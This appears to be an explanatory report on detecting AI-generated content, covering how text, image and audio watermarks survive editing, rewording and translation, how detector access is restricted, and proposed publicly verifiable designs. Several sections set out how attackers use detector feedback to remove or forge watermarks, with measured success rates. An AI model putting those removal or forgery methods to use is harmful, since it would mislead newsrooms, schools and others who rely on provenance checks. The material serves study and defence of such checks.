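A detector's settings may also change. Epoch AI recorded which versions of the classifiers it tested because their makers can update them without notice. A developer could also change a watermark threshold without announcing it.

Developers calculate false positive rates for text with no watermark, so even a published rate would not cover partly watermarked text, such as a press release that a person wrote and Claude then edited. There are few measurements of how often detectors flag such text.

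A confidence measure would make a detection result easier to interpret. The EU's draft rules called for one where feasible, according to HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026). A developer that withholds scores to deter tampering could still publish its false positive rate and its detection rates by length and subject. A university could then combine those rates with its own estimate of how many students submit marked text to work out how likely it is to accuse a student wrongly. From a yes alone, it can't tell whether that chance is nearer 3% or 62%.

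## Testing whether detectors hold up after editing

The detection rates given so far apply to unedited model output, but press releases rarely reach a newsroom unedited. Someone at the chemical company may have swapped a few words, a lawyer may have rewritten a paragraph, and someone else may have translated the whole release into German. Each change can weaken the watermark, so an editor who gets a negative result needs to know how much editing would make the detector miss a watermark.

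### Replacing some of the words

OpenAI tested whether its own watermark could still be detected after editing. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, reports that the detector found the watermark in 92% of unedited 400-token passages. The rate fell to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

The last two columns of the table show what those rates would mean for an editor who thought a passage 50% likely to carry the watermark before testing it. Both columns use a false positive rate of 1%, which was OpenAI's target in its tests.

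| Words replaced | Watermarks found | Chance of a watermark after a positive | Chance of a watermark after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99% | 7% |
| 10% | 66% | 99% | 26% |
| 25% | 17% | 94% | 46% |

When a passage has been heavily edited, a positive result is still good evidence that it is AI-generated, but a negative result becomes nearly worthless because it lowers the editor's estimate of that probability only from 50% to 46%.

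Detection falls faster than the share of changed words rises because the key's number for each word depends on the words just before it, so replacing one word also changes the numbers for the next few. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's text watermark, uses a formula that computes each token's number from that token and the three before it. The number survives only if all four are unchanged. If 10% of tokens change at random, about 66% (0.9⁴) of the numbers survive. If 25% change, about 32% do.

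In the worked example from the previous section, the watermark added 60 points to the score of a 400-token passage, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate was 448. Editing 10% of the tokens would cut those 60 points to about 39, and the share of marked passages caught would fall from about 72% to 33%. Editing 25% would leave about 19 points and a detection rate of about 8%. OpenAI's watermark has a higher detection rate before editing, but the rate declines in much the same way.

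Random synonym replacement is an artificial kind of editing. A lawyer who rewrites one paragraph of the press release leaves the pattern in the other paragraphs intact, so OpenAI's percentages are only a rough guide to how office editing affects the pattern.

*ByteMark* reports that four of five tested watermarks, including SynthID-Text, kept an AUC above 0.95 after random edits that either deleted 15% of the words or inserted 15% extra tokens. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a detector can have a high AUC and still miss many marked texts. If marked and unmarked scores both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches 50% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and only about 22% at 0.1%. An editor who has to avoid false accusations should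 therefore judge a detector by its detection rate at a stated false positive rate, not by its AUC.

### Editing predictable text

Editing does more damage to a watermark where the model's next word was already highly predictable. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee treat an edited text as a mixture in which some tokens still follow the watermark key and the rest look like human writing. In a text of n tokens, let the share that still follows the key be about n^(−p), and let the probability that the next token is not the model's most likely one be about n^(−q). As texts get longer, a Gumbel-max watermark is detectable when 2p + q is below 1. OpenAI's textGrain, in its basic form, requires p + q to be below 1/2.

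If the model has plenty of freedom, q is 0 and both conditions require p to be below 1/2, so neither watermark has an advantage. If q is 1/4, Gumbel-max tolerates p up to 3/8, but textGrain only up to 1/4. For 10,000 tokens, those limits correspond to surviving shares of about 3% for Gumbel-max and 10% for textGrain. This suggests that an edited technical statement is a harder case for textGrain than an edited opinion column, although the limits are not detection rates.

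Some of the loss comes from the detector. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, as text length grows, another test on the same token scores misses fewer edited texts than OpenAI's simple sum. Sander and colleagues gave less weight to tokens that the context made nearly certain, which improved detection on 200-token answers by 4 to 23 percentage points for every watermark they tried. A developer can make such improvements without changing how its model writes, but a newsroom with vetted access has to rely on whichever test the developer runs.

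### Rewording and translation

Replacing whole sentences damages a watermark much more than replacing words. Anthropic says Claude's watermark may persist through some editing but may be undetectable after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation. It gives no percentages for these limits.

Tests of published watermarks gave similar results. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) used a small language model to reword watermarked texts and kept only the versions whose meaning stayed close to the original. The SynthID-Text detector recognised one of the 59 kept versions whose originals it had recognised. The detectors for two other watermarks recognised none of 141 such versions.

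The experiment started from only 30 marked texts per watermark, so its percentages are only rough. Tamim and Khan also cite WaterPark, a much larger 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues that covered ten watermarks and three language models. There, moderate rewording cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single rewording by ChatGPT cut the detection rate of every watermark to below 30%.

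Summarising can also stop a detector from finding a watermark. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, asked GPT-4o to reword and to summarise five texts that carried SynthID-Text. The detector found the watermark in four of the originals and in none of the ten new versions. Five texts are too few to estimate a rate. Even the successful detections were marginal, since the highest score for an original was 0.527 and the threshold was 0.52.

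Submitting a longer passage helps much less if the text has been reworded, because there may be no signal left to add up. In tests from *VOW* (2026), one watermark's detection rate approached zero as the detector processed more of the reworded text.

Against people who deliberately try to remove it, no text watermark in these comparisons is dependable.

Most rewording is innocent, however, and the tool used may add its own watermark. If the chemical company drafts its statement with Claude and then uses ChatGPT in France to translate it into German, the translation may lose Anthropic's watermark and gain OpenAI's. An editor who suspects a text was translated should try the detector for the translation tool as well as the one for the model that likely wrote the original.

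### Excerpts and mixed documents

People also paste AI text into longer documents. Suppose someone adds 400 marked tokens from the worked example to 1,200 tokens written by a person. The watermark still adds about 60 points, but all 1,600 tokens now contribute chance variation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch about 20% of such articles, compared with 72% if it examined only the marked part.

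The editor could instead submit the article in four quarters. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each quarter would need a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.25%. If the marked text happened to fill one quarter, the detector would still catch it about half the time. Sander and colleagues automate this with a test that searches overlapping stretches of different lengths and corrects for the number of stretches it checks.

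They also describe a way to estimate how heavily a text has been edited. A developer can combine keys that depend on different numbers of preceding words. Editing disrupts the longer-context keys first, so the gap between their scores and those of the shorter-context keys indicates how much the text has changed. For a newsroom, "marked and then heavily edited" would be far more useful than a plain yes, but the detection service would have to return more than a yes or no.

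### Different results for the same watermark

Researchers who test SynthID-Text on freely downloadable models get widely different results even for unedited text.

| Test | Texts or length | False positives | Unedited texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamim and Khan | 30 texts | 5.4% of reworded human texts | 20% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% |
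| Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday | 5 texts | Not measured | 4 of 5 |
| Sander and colleagues | 200 tokens | 0.1% | 89% |

The tests used different models, subjects, watermark strengths and thresholds, and any of these can change the result. Tamim and Khan used a fixed cut-off with an "uncertain" band around it, and 80% of the unedited marked texts fell inside that band, so their 20% figure depends as much on the cut-off as on the watermark. Sander and colleagues set their threshold from the scores of 10,000 unmarked answers under ten keys, and had models answer everyday questions, which can be answered in many different ways.

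The way a company runs its model can also affect detection. Many services generate text faster with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The replacements may carry the watermark less well. When Sander and colleagues switched this on, detection of SynthID-Text in 200-token answers fell from 89% to 50%. For textGrain it fell from 89% to 67%, or to 84% with OpenAI's own procedure, which produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. So a change that no reader would notice can reduce detection as much as a fair amount of editing does, and an outsider usually can't tell whether a company has made it.

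Sander and colleagues also gave detection rates for subjects that OpenAI described only vaguely. Rijo found that OpenAI called detection on mathematics "substantially lower" without giving percentages in the text. In the Meta test, which used speculative decoding and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the best watermark reached a detection rate of 41% on competition mathematics, even with 2,048 tokens to examine. TextGrain with OpenAI's procedure reached 38%, and the others reached between 7% and 22%.

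On programming problems, without speculative decoding, the Meta test detected 46% of textGrain answers and 50% of SynthID-Text answers at 256 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues got much weaker results on code, which may be mostly because the answers in their test were short.

Developers' watermarks tend to do well in the developers' own comparisons, as OpenAI's textGrain did. Meta's researchers report that TextSeal2 performs about as well as textGrain on ordinary output and better under speculative decoding. Mistral reports that its Keyrings watermark beats SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2, detecting 91% to 95% of 256-token responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. All three companies' results may be accurate for the conditions they tested. Meta's researchers had to rebuild textGrain because OpenAI had not released the code, and they warn that the deployed settings may differ.

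The best-known test of a deployed text watermark comes from the original SynthID-Text paper, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google published in 2024 and *Watermarking* (2026) summarises. Their evaluation included about 20 million live Gemini responses, which support the finding that users' feedback was no worse for watermarked answers. People sometimes wrongly cite that number as evidence that the detector works at scale. The paper also reported that editing and paraphrasing weaken detection.

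*Watermarking* cautions that even a precise average detection rate doesn't guarantee the result for the next document. The editor can't use a rate measured on psychology passages to determine how likely the detector is to catch this particular release about a chemical spill.

### How robust the law expects a mark to be

These figures can't settle whether a watermark is robust enough for the AI Act, because the Act sets no numerical threshold. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday make the same complaint about California's transparency law, which requires marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. OpenAI could therefore cite the 92% result and a critic the 17% result from the same test.

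*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), an expert study funded by the European Commission, compares watermarks, metadata, logs, classifiers and marks built into a model's structure. It judges them on effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. Puccetti concludes that existing methods come close to meeting each requirement separately but that no single method meets them all.

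The obstacle is that robustness conflicts with reliability, which in this study includes how hard a watermark is to forge. A watermark that survives substantial editing also survives when somebody changes what the text says, so the altered statement is still attributed to the developer. Signed metadata doesn't have this weakness, because changing the file breaks the signature, but it is easy to remove. Puccetti recommends using both for general-purpose text but admits that this only partly helps, because somebody can remove the metadata and alter the words while the watermark remains.

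If the chemical company said that its statement came from Claude and that a rival had doctored it, a robust watermark would support the first claim but wouldn't show whether the second was true. A fragile signature could have revealed the change, but only if the newsroom had received the signed file.

Puccetti nevertheless calls current techniques effective, robust and reliable, with a few weaknesses. Puccetti finished the manuscript in January 2026, nine months before OpenAI published its editing results. Those results support calling text watermarks robust only against light editing.

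### Images, audio and video

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday list the ordinary changes that watermarks face. For images, these include compression, cropping, rotation, resizing and colour changes. For audio, they include background noise, re-encoding, and changes in pitch or speed. The paper found no standard test for any type of content, so two companies that both call their watermarks robust may have run different tests.

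Public detection makes these claims much easier to check. An editor can generate 100 images with ChatGPT, crop them the way the picture desk normally would, and upload them to OpenAI's verification page. If the page recognises 90, the true recognition rate for that kind of crop is probably between 83% and 94%. Without special access to Meta's systems, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed cropped images.

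Measuring false positives takes much more work. Someone who uploads 3,000 unmarked photographs and gets no flags can be fairly confident that the false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, but Google's daily limits and ban on bulk checking make that test impractical on its public portal. A picture that the detector still flags after one round of compression might also be missed after the next, and a yes-or-no result wouldn't show that it was close to being missed.

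### Whether signed metadata survives

Signed metadata either verifies or doesn't, so there is no gradual decline to measure. The practical question is how often the metadata reaches the reader. Besides screenshots and format changes, OpenAI says that uploading, downloading and resizing can destroy it, and Anthropic adds re-saving. Neither company says how often this happens.

Metadata losses compound each time a file is processed. Suppose the photograph of the burning plant goes through an image editor, a press website and a messaging app, and each preserves the metadata 80% of the time. Only about 51% of such photographs would then reach the newsroom with the metadata intact.

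An audit of an online platform needs to measure separately how often the platform keeps the metadata and how often it shows that information to users, because a platform could keep all of the metadata and display none of it. Anybody can measure both by posting signed files, looking at what visitors see, then downloading the files and checking them with standard software. The tester doesn't need a detection key, the developer's approval or any statistics beyond counting.

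### Classifiers on edited text and unusual writers

A classifier has an advantage over a watermark when another chatbot has reworded Claude's text. The new wording no longer follows Claude's watermark key, but it may still read like AI writing because a model generated it. The classifier can detect this only if it recognises the style of the model that did the rewording.

A classifier's errors are harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues note that reported false positive rates for classifiers are typically no lower than 1 in 1,000. Older classifiers are less accurate on text from newer models because that text is more like a person's writing. Even unedited AI text can escape detection because of its style, as some imitations of particular authors did in Epoch AI's test.

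Classifiers and watermark detectors can both mislead when someone writes in a second language. A classifier may produce a false positive by mistaking the person's own style for a machine's. A watermark detector doesn't look at style, but many second-language writers use a chatbot to correct their grammar. The detector can then flag the text correctly, and a teacher may still wrongly conclude that the chatbot did the thinking. OpenAI raised this concern in 2024 when it explained why it was holding back an earlier text watermark. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no company has since published results for its deployed watermark broken down by language or user group.

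Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's textGrain report, told 樊 that the method can work in any language but that settings tuned on English need retuning for Chinese. A good result on English psychology passages is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on a Chinese press release.

### Which figures an outsider can repeat

| Figure | Who has produced it | What an outsider needs to repeat it |
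|---|---|---|
| Detection of OpenAI's text watermark after editing | OpenAI | Marked text from the API and approved access to the detector |
| Detection of Claude's text watermark after editing | No published rate from Anthropic | Text from Claude and approved access to the detector |
| Detection of SynthID-Text on open models | Several independent groups, and Meta | A downloadable model and the public code |
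| Detection of image watermarks after cropping or compression | Developers and journalists | The public checking pages |
| Survival of signed metadata on a platform | Anyone who runs the test | An account and standard software |
| Classifier error rates | Classifier makers and independent testers | Access to the classifier and texts of known origin |

OpenAI's API customers can switch the watermark on or off for certain models, an option Claude's users don't have. An approved researcher can therefore generate marked and unmarked text from the same model, edit both and submit them to the detector. This would test OpenAI's own figures of 66% and 17%, and the unmarked texts would show the live detector's false positive rate. Any customer can also compare the quality of marked and unmarked writing, even without access to the detector.

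OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source. Outsiders could then repeat its experiments on other models without approval, though this would test the method and not the settings ChatGPT uses.

People who can't query a deployed detector can't check claims made by its developer or its critics. After Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, a GitHub tool that supposedly removed it received more than 10,000 stars within a week. Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that the tool worked, and its users couldn't check because they couldn't run Anthropic's detector on the result.

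## Deciding how much of a detector to release

The main argument for keeping detectors secret is that people who tamper with a mark can use the detector's results to check whether they have succeeded. If Anthropic's detector had been public in August, the GitHub tool's users could have found out within minutes whether the tool worked, and so could a spammer looking for one that did.

Some experts also criticize keeping detectors secret. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* that Scott Aaronson, the former OpenAI researcher who proposed the Gumbel-max watermark, was "gratified" that the EU had passed its marking law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools. Researchers had mostly taken the danger of public detectors for granted, but Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University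 of Maryland measured it in October 2026.

### What different answers give away

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small downloadable model, to generate watermarked answers to 1,000 everyday questions. The answers averaged 360 tokens, and the detector had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. They then tried to remove the watermark with no detector, with a detector that answered yes or no, and with one that showed a score for every word. To test forgery, they tried to make 1,000 human-written answers, averaging 220 tokens, test positive for the watermark.

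The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against the basic Gumbel-max watermark.

| Attempt | No detector | Yes-or-no answers | Word-by-word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, whole text rewritten | 70% | 81% | Nearly 100% |
| Removal, a tenth of the text changed | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72% |
| Forgery, whole text rewritten | 0% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Forgery, a tenth of the text changed | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56% |

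A detector's yes-or-no answers helped attackers a little with removing watermarks. With the answers, rewriting succeeded more often than without them and, across the four watermark versions compared, changed the text about 15% less. The answers made almost no difference to removal by light editing, and attempts to forge a watermark still failed more than 99 times in 100.

Word-by-word scores made tampering far easier. People could remove most watermarks while leaving nine-tenths of the text unchanged, and forge a watermark on more than half of the human-written answers. On the Maryland watermark, which favours words from a list that the key determines, forgery by rewriting rose from 1.1% when the detector gave only yes-or-no results to 79% when it gave full scores. Milis and colleagues conclude that a developer should not release a fully transparent detector.

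A single p-value for the whole passage revealed about as much as a score for every word, so publishing only the overall score would not help. According to the news site PYMNTS, an earlier draft of the EU's Code would have required signatories to let people verify content "with confidence scores", which is close to publishing an overall score.

The amount of detail in a detector's answers therefore matters more to the risk of forgery than whether the public can query it. A developer that gave detailed scores to 500 approved organisations could face a greater risk than one that gave everybody a yes or no, since one dishonest employee or stolen password would be enough to give a forger access to the scores. OpenAI restricts both who can query its text detector and what they get back, and on these figures the second restriction provides most of the protection against forgery.

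### What the success rates leave out

The case for public yes-or-no answers is weaker than the table suggests, because a public detector also shows people when they have failed to remove a watermark. Suppose 100 students each have a chatbot rewrite a watermarked essay. Without a public detector, about 70 remove the watermark, and the other 30 hand in essays that the university's detector will flag. With one, about 81 remove it, and the other 19 can see that they have failed and either try again or write the essay themselves. Those 19 attempts count as failures in the experiment, but the university would catch none of them if it used the same detector.

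A detector that only universities can query may deter some cheating because students can't be sure their cheating will go undetected. The same uncertainty hurts a student who wrote every word of an essay but can't find out beforehand that the detector will flag it by chance.

Public answers would also let someone alter a genuine Claude statement and confirm that it still tests positive before sending it to the newsroom. The low forgery rates in the table provide little reassurance against this, because the person doesn't have to forge a statement from scratch.

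Other evidence favours openness. The model that rewrote the answers in the experiment was even smaller than the one that wrote them, and Milis and colleagues describe their attempts without a detector as weaker than the best available. They cite Diaa and colleagues, who trained rewriting models that evaded every watermark they tried, without a detector and with hardly any loss of quality. As people get better at removing watermarks without a detector, having one helps them less.

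People can also sometimes forge a watermark without a detector, by learning about it from a large collection of marked text. This worked on most texts when the key's number for each word depended on the two words before it, but on at most 3% when the number depended on the previous three. The developer can reduce this risk by making the number depend on more words, but editing then damages the watermark more easily.

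How far the results apply to ChatGPT and Claude is uncertain. The table leaves out OpenAI's textGrain, which came out only days before the paper, and SynthID-Text, which the team tested only as part of its proposed split-key design. One research group ran all the tests, using its own copies of the watermarks and mostly answers to everyday questions. I wouldn't be surprised if other groups got different percentages, but the gaps between 0.6% and 21% and between 0.3% and 56% are too large to put down to chance.

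### Images and audio

For images, developers have published reasons for restricting access but no comparable measurements. *SynthID-Image*, published in October 2025 when only trusted testers could use Google's detector, argues that every widening of access gives attackers more to work with. Releasing the detector model itself makes the watermark particularly easy to remove and may help attackers target similar models that the company keeps private. A query service gives them less information. Google DeepMind considers perfect security impossible, so it aimed to make tampering too expensive to carry out on a large scale.

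A query service is also easier to fix than released software. If somebody finds a new way to fool the detector, the developer can update the service the same day. The developer can't recall released copies, which people can study for as long as they like.

The finding that a detector's yes-or-no answers reveal little may not hold for images. A reader may notice if somebody changes a tenth of the words in a press release, but nobody will notice a tiny change to every pixel of a photograph. People who tamper with images can therefore try far more changes without being noticed, and yes-or-no answers could help them more.

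Yet the companies have opened image and audio detection to everyone and kept text detection closed, which is the opposite of what this worry would suggest. In 2025, Google's first portal, *SynthID Detector*, showed early testers which segments of a recording and which areas of an image probably carried the watermark. For text, that level of detail made forgery much easier. Google's announcement includes no evidence on whether it does the same for images or audio.

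Opening these tools has at least let outsiders find their faults. After the California and EU rules took effect, Indicator tested thirteen companies' detection tools and concluded that they needed improvement.

### Coarse and random answers

Honest users pay for coarse answers in lost information, since a yes hides whether a passage barely passed the threshold or cleared it easily.

Letting the detector also answer "can't tell" would recover some of this. *SynthID-Image* describes a detector that compares a file's score with the scores of known marked and unmarked images, and abstains when the evidence doesn't clearly favour either. The developer can then keep both false positives and false negatives low by having the detector abstain more often. The third answer would also give slightly more help to people tampering with a mark, though Milis and colleagues did not test how much.

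They also mention another defence, which is to answer at random when a score is close to the threshold. This would make the detector less reliable for honest users. Suppose the detector in the worked example flipped a coin whenever a 400-token passage scored within 10 points of the threshold of 465. About a third of marked passages would fall in that band. The detection rate would barely change, but the false positive rate would roughly double, to 2 in 1,000, because many more unmarked passages score just below the threshold than just above it.

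### Rate limits and delays

The rewriting attempts in the experiment needed only a few yes-or-no answers per text, so a limit of 20 checks a day would not stop a student with one essay. It would slow down somebody with 1,000 spam articles, who would need 250 days on a single account at five checks per article.

Under the same limit, a researcher would need almost 14 years to check 100,000 news articles. Platforms would have similar trouble. *SynthID-Image* expects detectors to run much more often than embedders, because social networks, search engines and companies that collect training data may want to check most of what they handle. The Code's exemption for verified experts solves the problem for the researcher, but not for a small platform or an independent blogger.

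A service could also delay its answers. If each took an hour, someone tampering with a text who needed each result before making the next change would wait five hours for five answers, while a researcher could submit everything at once and collect the results later. But someone tampering with many texts could work on them at the same time, and an hour is a long time for an editor covering breaking news.

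### Identity checks

Rate limits do little if people can open unlimited accounts, so developers tend to combine them with identity checks. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants for the vetted version of Google's portal to be active journalists or verification professionals. They also had to apply from a work email address linked to a Google account, which Google said was for security. Selected applicants could expect an answer within a few weeks, which would be too late for the newsroom's story about the chemical spill.

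Freelancers could enter "freelance/independent" on the form instead of a publisher, but applicants also had to confirm that their address belonged to a news or verification organisation. Google also warned that it might not be able to support institutions in some countries for legal reasons.

Identity checks let a developer trace misuse and withdraw access. They also give it a list of who is checking content. With that list and a record of requests, the developer could see which journalists were investigating its own product or one of its large customers.

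### The privacy of uploaded content

The editor could avoid exposing the document to a query service by running the detector on the newsroom's own computer. But with today's secret-key text watermarks, releasing the detector lets anyone who inspects the software see the full scores, so the watermark loses the protection that a query service gives it.

The Code encourages developers to accept derived versions, but these are hard to make for text. The detector has to recompute the key's numbers from the exact words, which it can't do from a summary or an ordinary fingerprint.

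Deleting uploads immediately, as the Code requires, protects the user but makes abuse harder to spot. A service can detect that somebody is submitting slight variations of one text only if it keeps some information about the earlier versions. An exact hash isn't enough, because the service needs a fingerprint that stays similar when the text does, and that reveals more about the content. Counting the requests from each account is much less intrusive, but it doesn't distinguish a fact-checker with 50 documents from somebody submitting 50 variations of one.

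The person who wrote the text has privacy interests too. Rijo notes that OpenAI's text detector does not identify the user or reveal prompts and conversations. An editor who gets a positive result does not learn who at the chemical company used ChatGPT.

### Results in untrained hands

OpenAI restricts its text detector because of the risk of errors, and describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Public use would produce more errors because people would run more checks. Google already handles roughly a million checks a day for other media. If people ran that many on unmarked text, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false flags a day.

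People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct flag. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark can appear on text the model only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking. Stan also notes that a newspaper may publish an article written entirely by AI without labelling it. A reader who ran the detector on a news site might therefore wrongly accuse a newspaper of breaking the law.

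These mistakes would mostly affect people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that marking mostly burdens those who use the tools properly. Someone who wants to deceive can reword the text first, but a second-language writer who asked Claude to correct an email probably won't.

However, keeping the detector closed doesn't stop untrained people from making accusations. A suspicious teacher without access to Anthropic's detector can paste a student's essay into a classifier, whose error rates are harder to predict. Vetting also doesn't ensure that approved users understand the results. On its form, Google asked applicants where they worked but didn't ask whether they knew what a false positive rate was.

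A developer could reduce the harm by giving the public a stricter detector. At a false positive rate of 1 in 20,000, a million checks of unmarked text would produce about 50 false flags instead of 10,000. At that rate, the detector in the worked example would miss most marked passages of 400 tokens but catch about 97% of those with 1,600 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words. The developer could set the detector to reject passages much shorter than that.

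Approved organisations could keep the more sensitive setting. A student whose essay tested positive at the university could then run the public check. A negative result would show that the essay scored between the two thresholds. Such a score is weaker evidence of a watermark than a score above both, though it would not prove the student's innocence.

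## Choosing a design that outsiders can verify but not forge

Yes-or-no answers, rate limits and vetting protect a detector that depends on a secret key. They don't help an editor who doubts the developer's answer or can't send it a confidential document. Researchers have proposed several designs that let outsiders check more for themselves without being able to forge the mark, but none yet does this well for a short, edited press release.

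### Hiding a signature in the words

Signed metadata relies on a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the developer can create. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write such a signature into the text itself.

The developer generates a private key and a matching public key, then publishes the public key and a random string that both the generator and the detector use. The model writes a short opening block (16 characters in the most compact version) as it normally would. The developer's software signs this block with the private key, and the rest of the text encodes the resulting 328-bit signature.

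The software embeds the signature's bits by trial and error. A public formula turns any block of text into a bit that looks random. Suppose the press release so far reads "The fire broke out at" and the next bit of the signature is 1. The model continues with "about 4 a.m. on", and the software computes the bit for that block. If the bit is 0, the software discards the block and the model generates another, perhaps "dawn on Tuesday". Half of all blocks match by chance, so each block takes two tries on average. A block can carry two bits instead, but it then takes about four tries.

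To check a text, the editor's software reads the opening block and applies the formula to the blocks after it to recover the bits. It then uses the public key to test whether those bits form a valid signature of the opening block. If it doesn't know where the signature starts, it tries every possible starting point. The newsroom can do all this on its own computer.

The method has no threshold to set and practically no false positives, because ordinary text would trigger one only if it contained a valid signature by accident. An editor could therefore try 20 developers' public keys with almost no risk of a false match, whereas with statistical watermarks each additional key raises the overall false positive rate.

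Predictable text is a problem here too, because when only one word fits and it gives the wrong bit, more tries won't help. Fairoze and colleagues therefore add an error-correcting code, which lengthens the signature to 360 bits and lets the detector repair a couple of wrong blocks.

But the code can't repair much editing. The formula for each block also depends on the blocks before it, so changing one word scrambles the bits that follow. A complete signature took up about 1,000 tokens in the compact versions and about 2,000 with longer blocks. If someone changes one token in 1,000 at random, a 1,000-token signature survives only about 37% of the time, and if they change one in 100, it almost never survives. OpenAI's statistical watermark tolerated far more editing.

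A developer can repeat the signature throughout a long document, so that one intact copy is enough to verify it. But a press release of 400 tokens is too short to hold one copy. In the experiments, the software stopped the model from ending its answer until the signature was complete, which could make the answer longer than the user requested.

The protection against forgery is also limited. The signature covers only the opening block, and the proof applies only to forgeries that share no run of that length with genuine output, so it does not rule out forgeries that reuse a short piece of real text. Anyone can also paste a whole signed passage into their own document.

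GPT-4 Turbo graded 250 completions with the signature and 250 without, and found no clear difference in quality. But it gave even the ordinary output low and widely varying marks, so the test could easily have missed a small loss of quality. Fairoze and colleagues recommend the method for long texts that are unlikely to be edited, such as a report that a company publishes exactly as the model wrote it.

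### Why one public mark can't do both jobs

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Two Halves Make a Whole* that a single public mark can't be both robust to edits and unforgeable, so better engineering can't give a public signature both properties.

Suppose Claude writes "The leak poses no danger to residents" in a long statement, and somebody deletes the "no". Only one word has changed, so a robust detector should still report the mark. But Claude never made this claim, so if the mark is unforgeable, the detector should reject the altered statement. A detector that answers only yes or no can't do both. The developer could avoid the contradiction by treating any text within ten edits of the original as genuine, but the altered statement would then count as genuine.

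Fan and colleagues get around this by embedding two public marks, a robust one and an unforgeable one. If an editor finds only the robust mark, somebody has probably changed the text since the model wrote it. The European Commission study similarly advises combining a watermark with signed metadata, but here both marks are in the words, so they survive being pasted into an email. The team built the scheme on a small model, OPT-2.7B, and reports only a marginal loss of quality.

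Images have more room for hidden data, but the same conflict takes another form. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) proposes computing a compact description of the image that stays the same after cropping or compression. The developer signs this description, then hides it and the signature in the pixels with an ordinary watermark. A public detector extracts both, verifies the signature and checks that the description still fits the image.

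They prove that this works if its components are good enough, but show that today's components aren't. Space is the smaller problem. A compact signature at the usual level of security takes 384 bits, while TrustMark, a publicly available image watermark, could hold at most 200. The developer could hide a short database reference instead, but then nobody could check the image while the database was offline.

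The bigger problem is the description, because visibly different pictures must never have matching descriptions. Otherwise, a forger could attach a genuine signature to a different picture. On unaltered pictures, the best models distinguished matching from unrelated pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.99. When pictures were altered in barely visible ways to mislead one leading model, its AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.057, far worse than guessing.

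Apple had this problem in 2021, when it put a similar model, NeuralHash, on users' devices to find images of child abuse, and outsiders quickly fooled it. The newer models in the experiment were somewhat harder to fool, so the problem may lessen as image models improve. The experiment covered only models available by early 2025.

### Counting votes instead of recovering a signature

In DHMark (Fu and colleagues, August 2026), the developer signs a 32-bit code and stores it in a public registry. The text only has to contain enough evidence to identify that code, not the signature itself.

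The software turns the code into 96 yes-or-no questions, each about three of its bits, such as whether an odd number of them are ones. Each word the model could write next counts as a yes or no to one of these questions, and the model favours words that give the correct answer. To check a text, a detector takes the majority answer to each question and looks for a registry entry that matches. A few wrong answers do no harm, so DHMark can tolerate editing as statistical watermarks do.

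The team tested it on 30 texts of 2,000 tokens. The detector accepted all 30 before editing, and at least 29 after each of eight types of edit, including replacing a tenth of the tokens and cutting off the last quarter. With 500-token texts, it accepted 24 of 30 after a tenth of the tokens were randomly deleted. The tests didn't include rewording or translation, which do the most damage to other text watermarks.

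The detector also rejected all 90 texts it should have, but 90 texts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3%, and the result doesn't fit the published formula. Unmarked text should match about half of any entry's answers by chance. Since the detector accepted texts that matched at least half, it should have accepted roughly half of the unmarked texts, and nearly all of them at the looser threshold of 30% that the paper also tried. It reportedly accepted none at either threshold, so the program probably computes its score in some other way. Someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its results.

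DHMark's prototype also uses a placeholder for the scheme's most important step. That step should require the developer's private key to work out how a word votes while the model is writing, but let anyone confirm the vote afterwards. If outsiders could work out the votes themselves, they could write text that matched an existing registry entry.

Even a finished version might not help the newsroom, because the detector requires a text's "public context", which in the paper includes the prompt and the model's settings. An editor who has only the press release doesn't know what prompt the chemical company used, and the company may not want the developer to publish it.

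### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues let the public detect a watermark. They don't try to make forgery impossible, but they give the developer a way to catch people who misuse the detector.

The developer creates two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. For each word, the model follows one of the keys at random. A marked passage therefore scores high under both keys, and the public can test it with the published one.

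The developer runs two tests. Its watermark test uses the average of the two scores. Its tampering test uses the difference between them:

T = S_pub − S_priv

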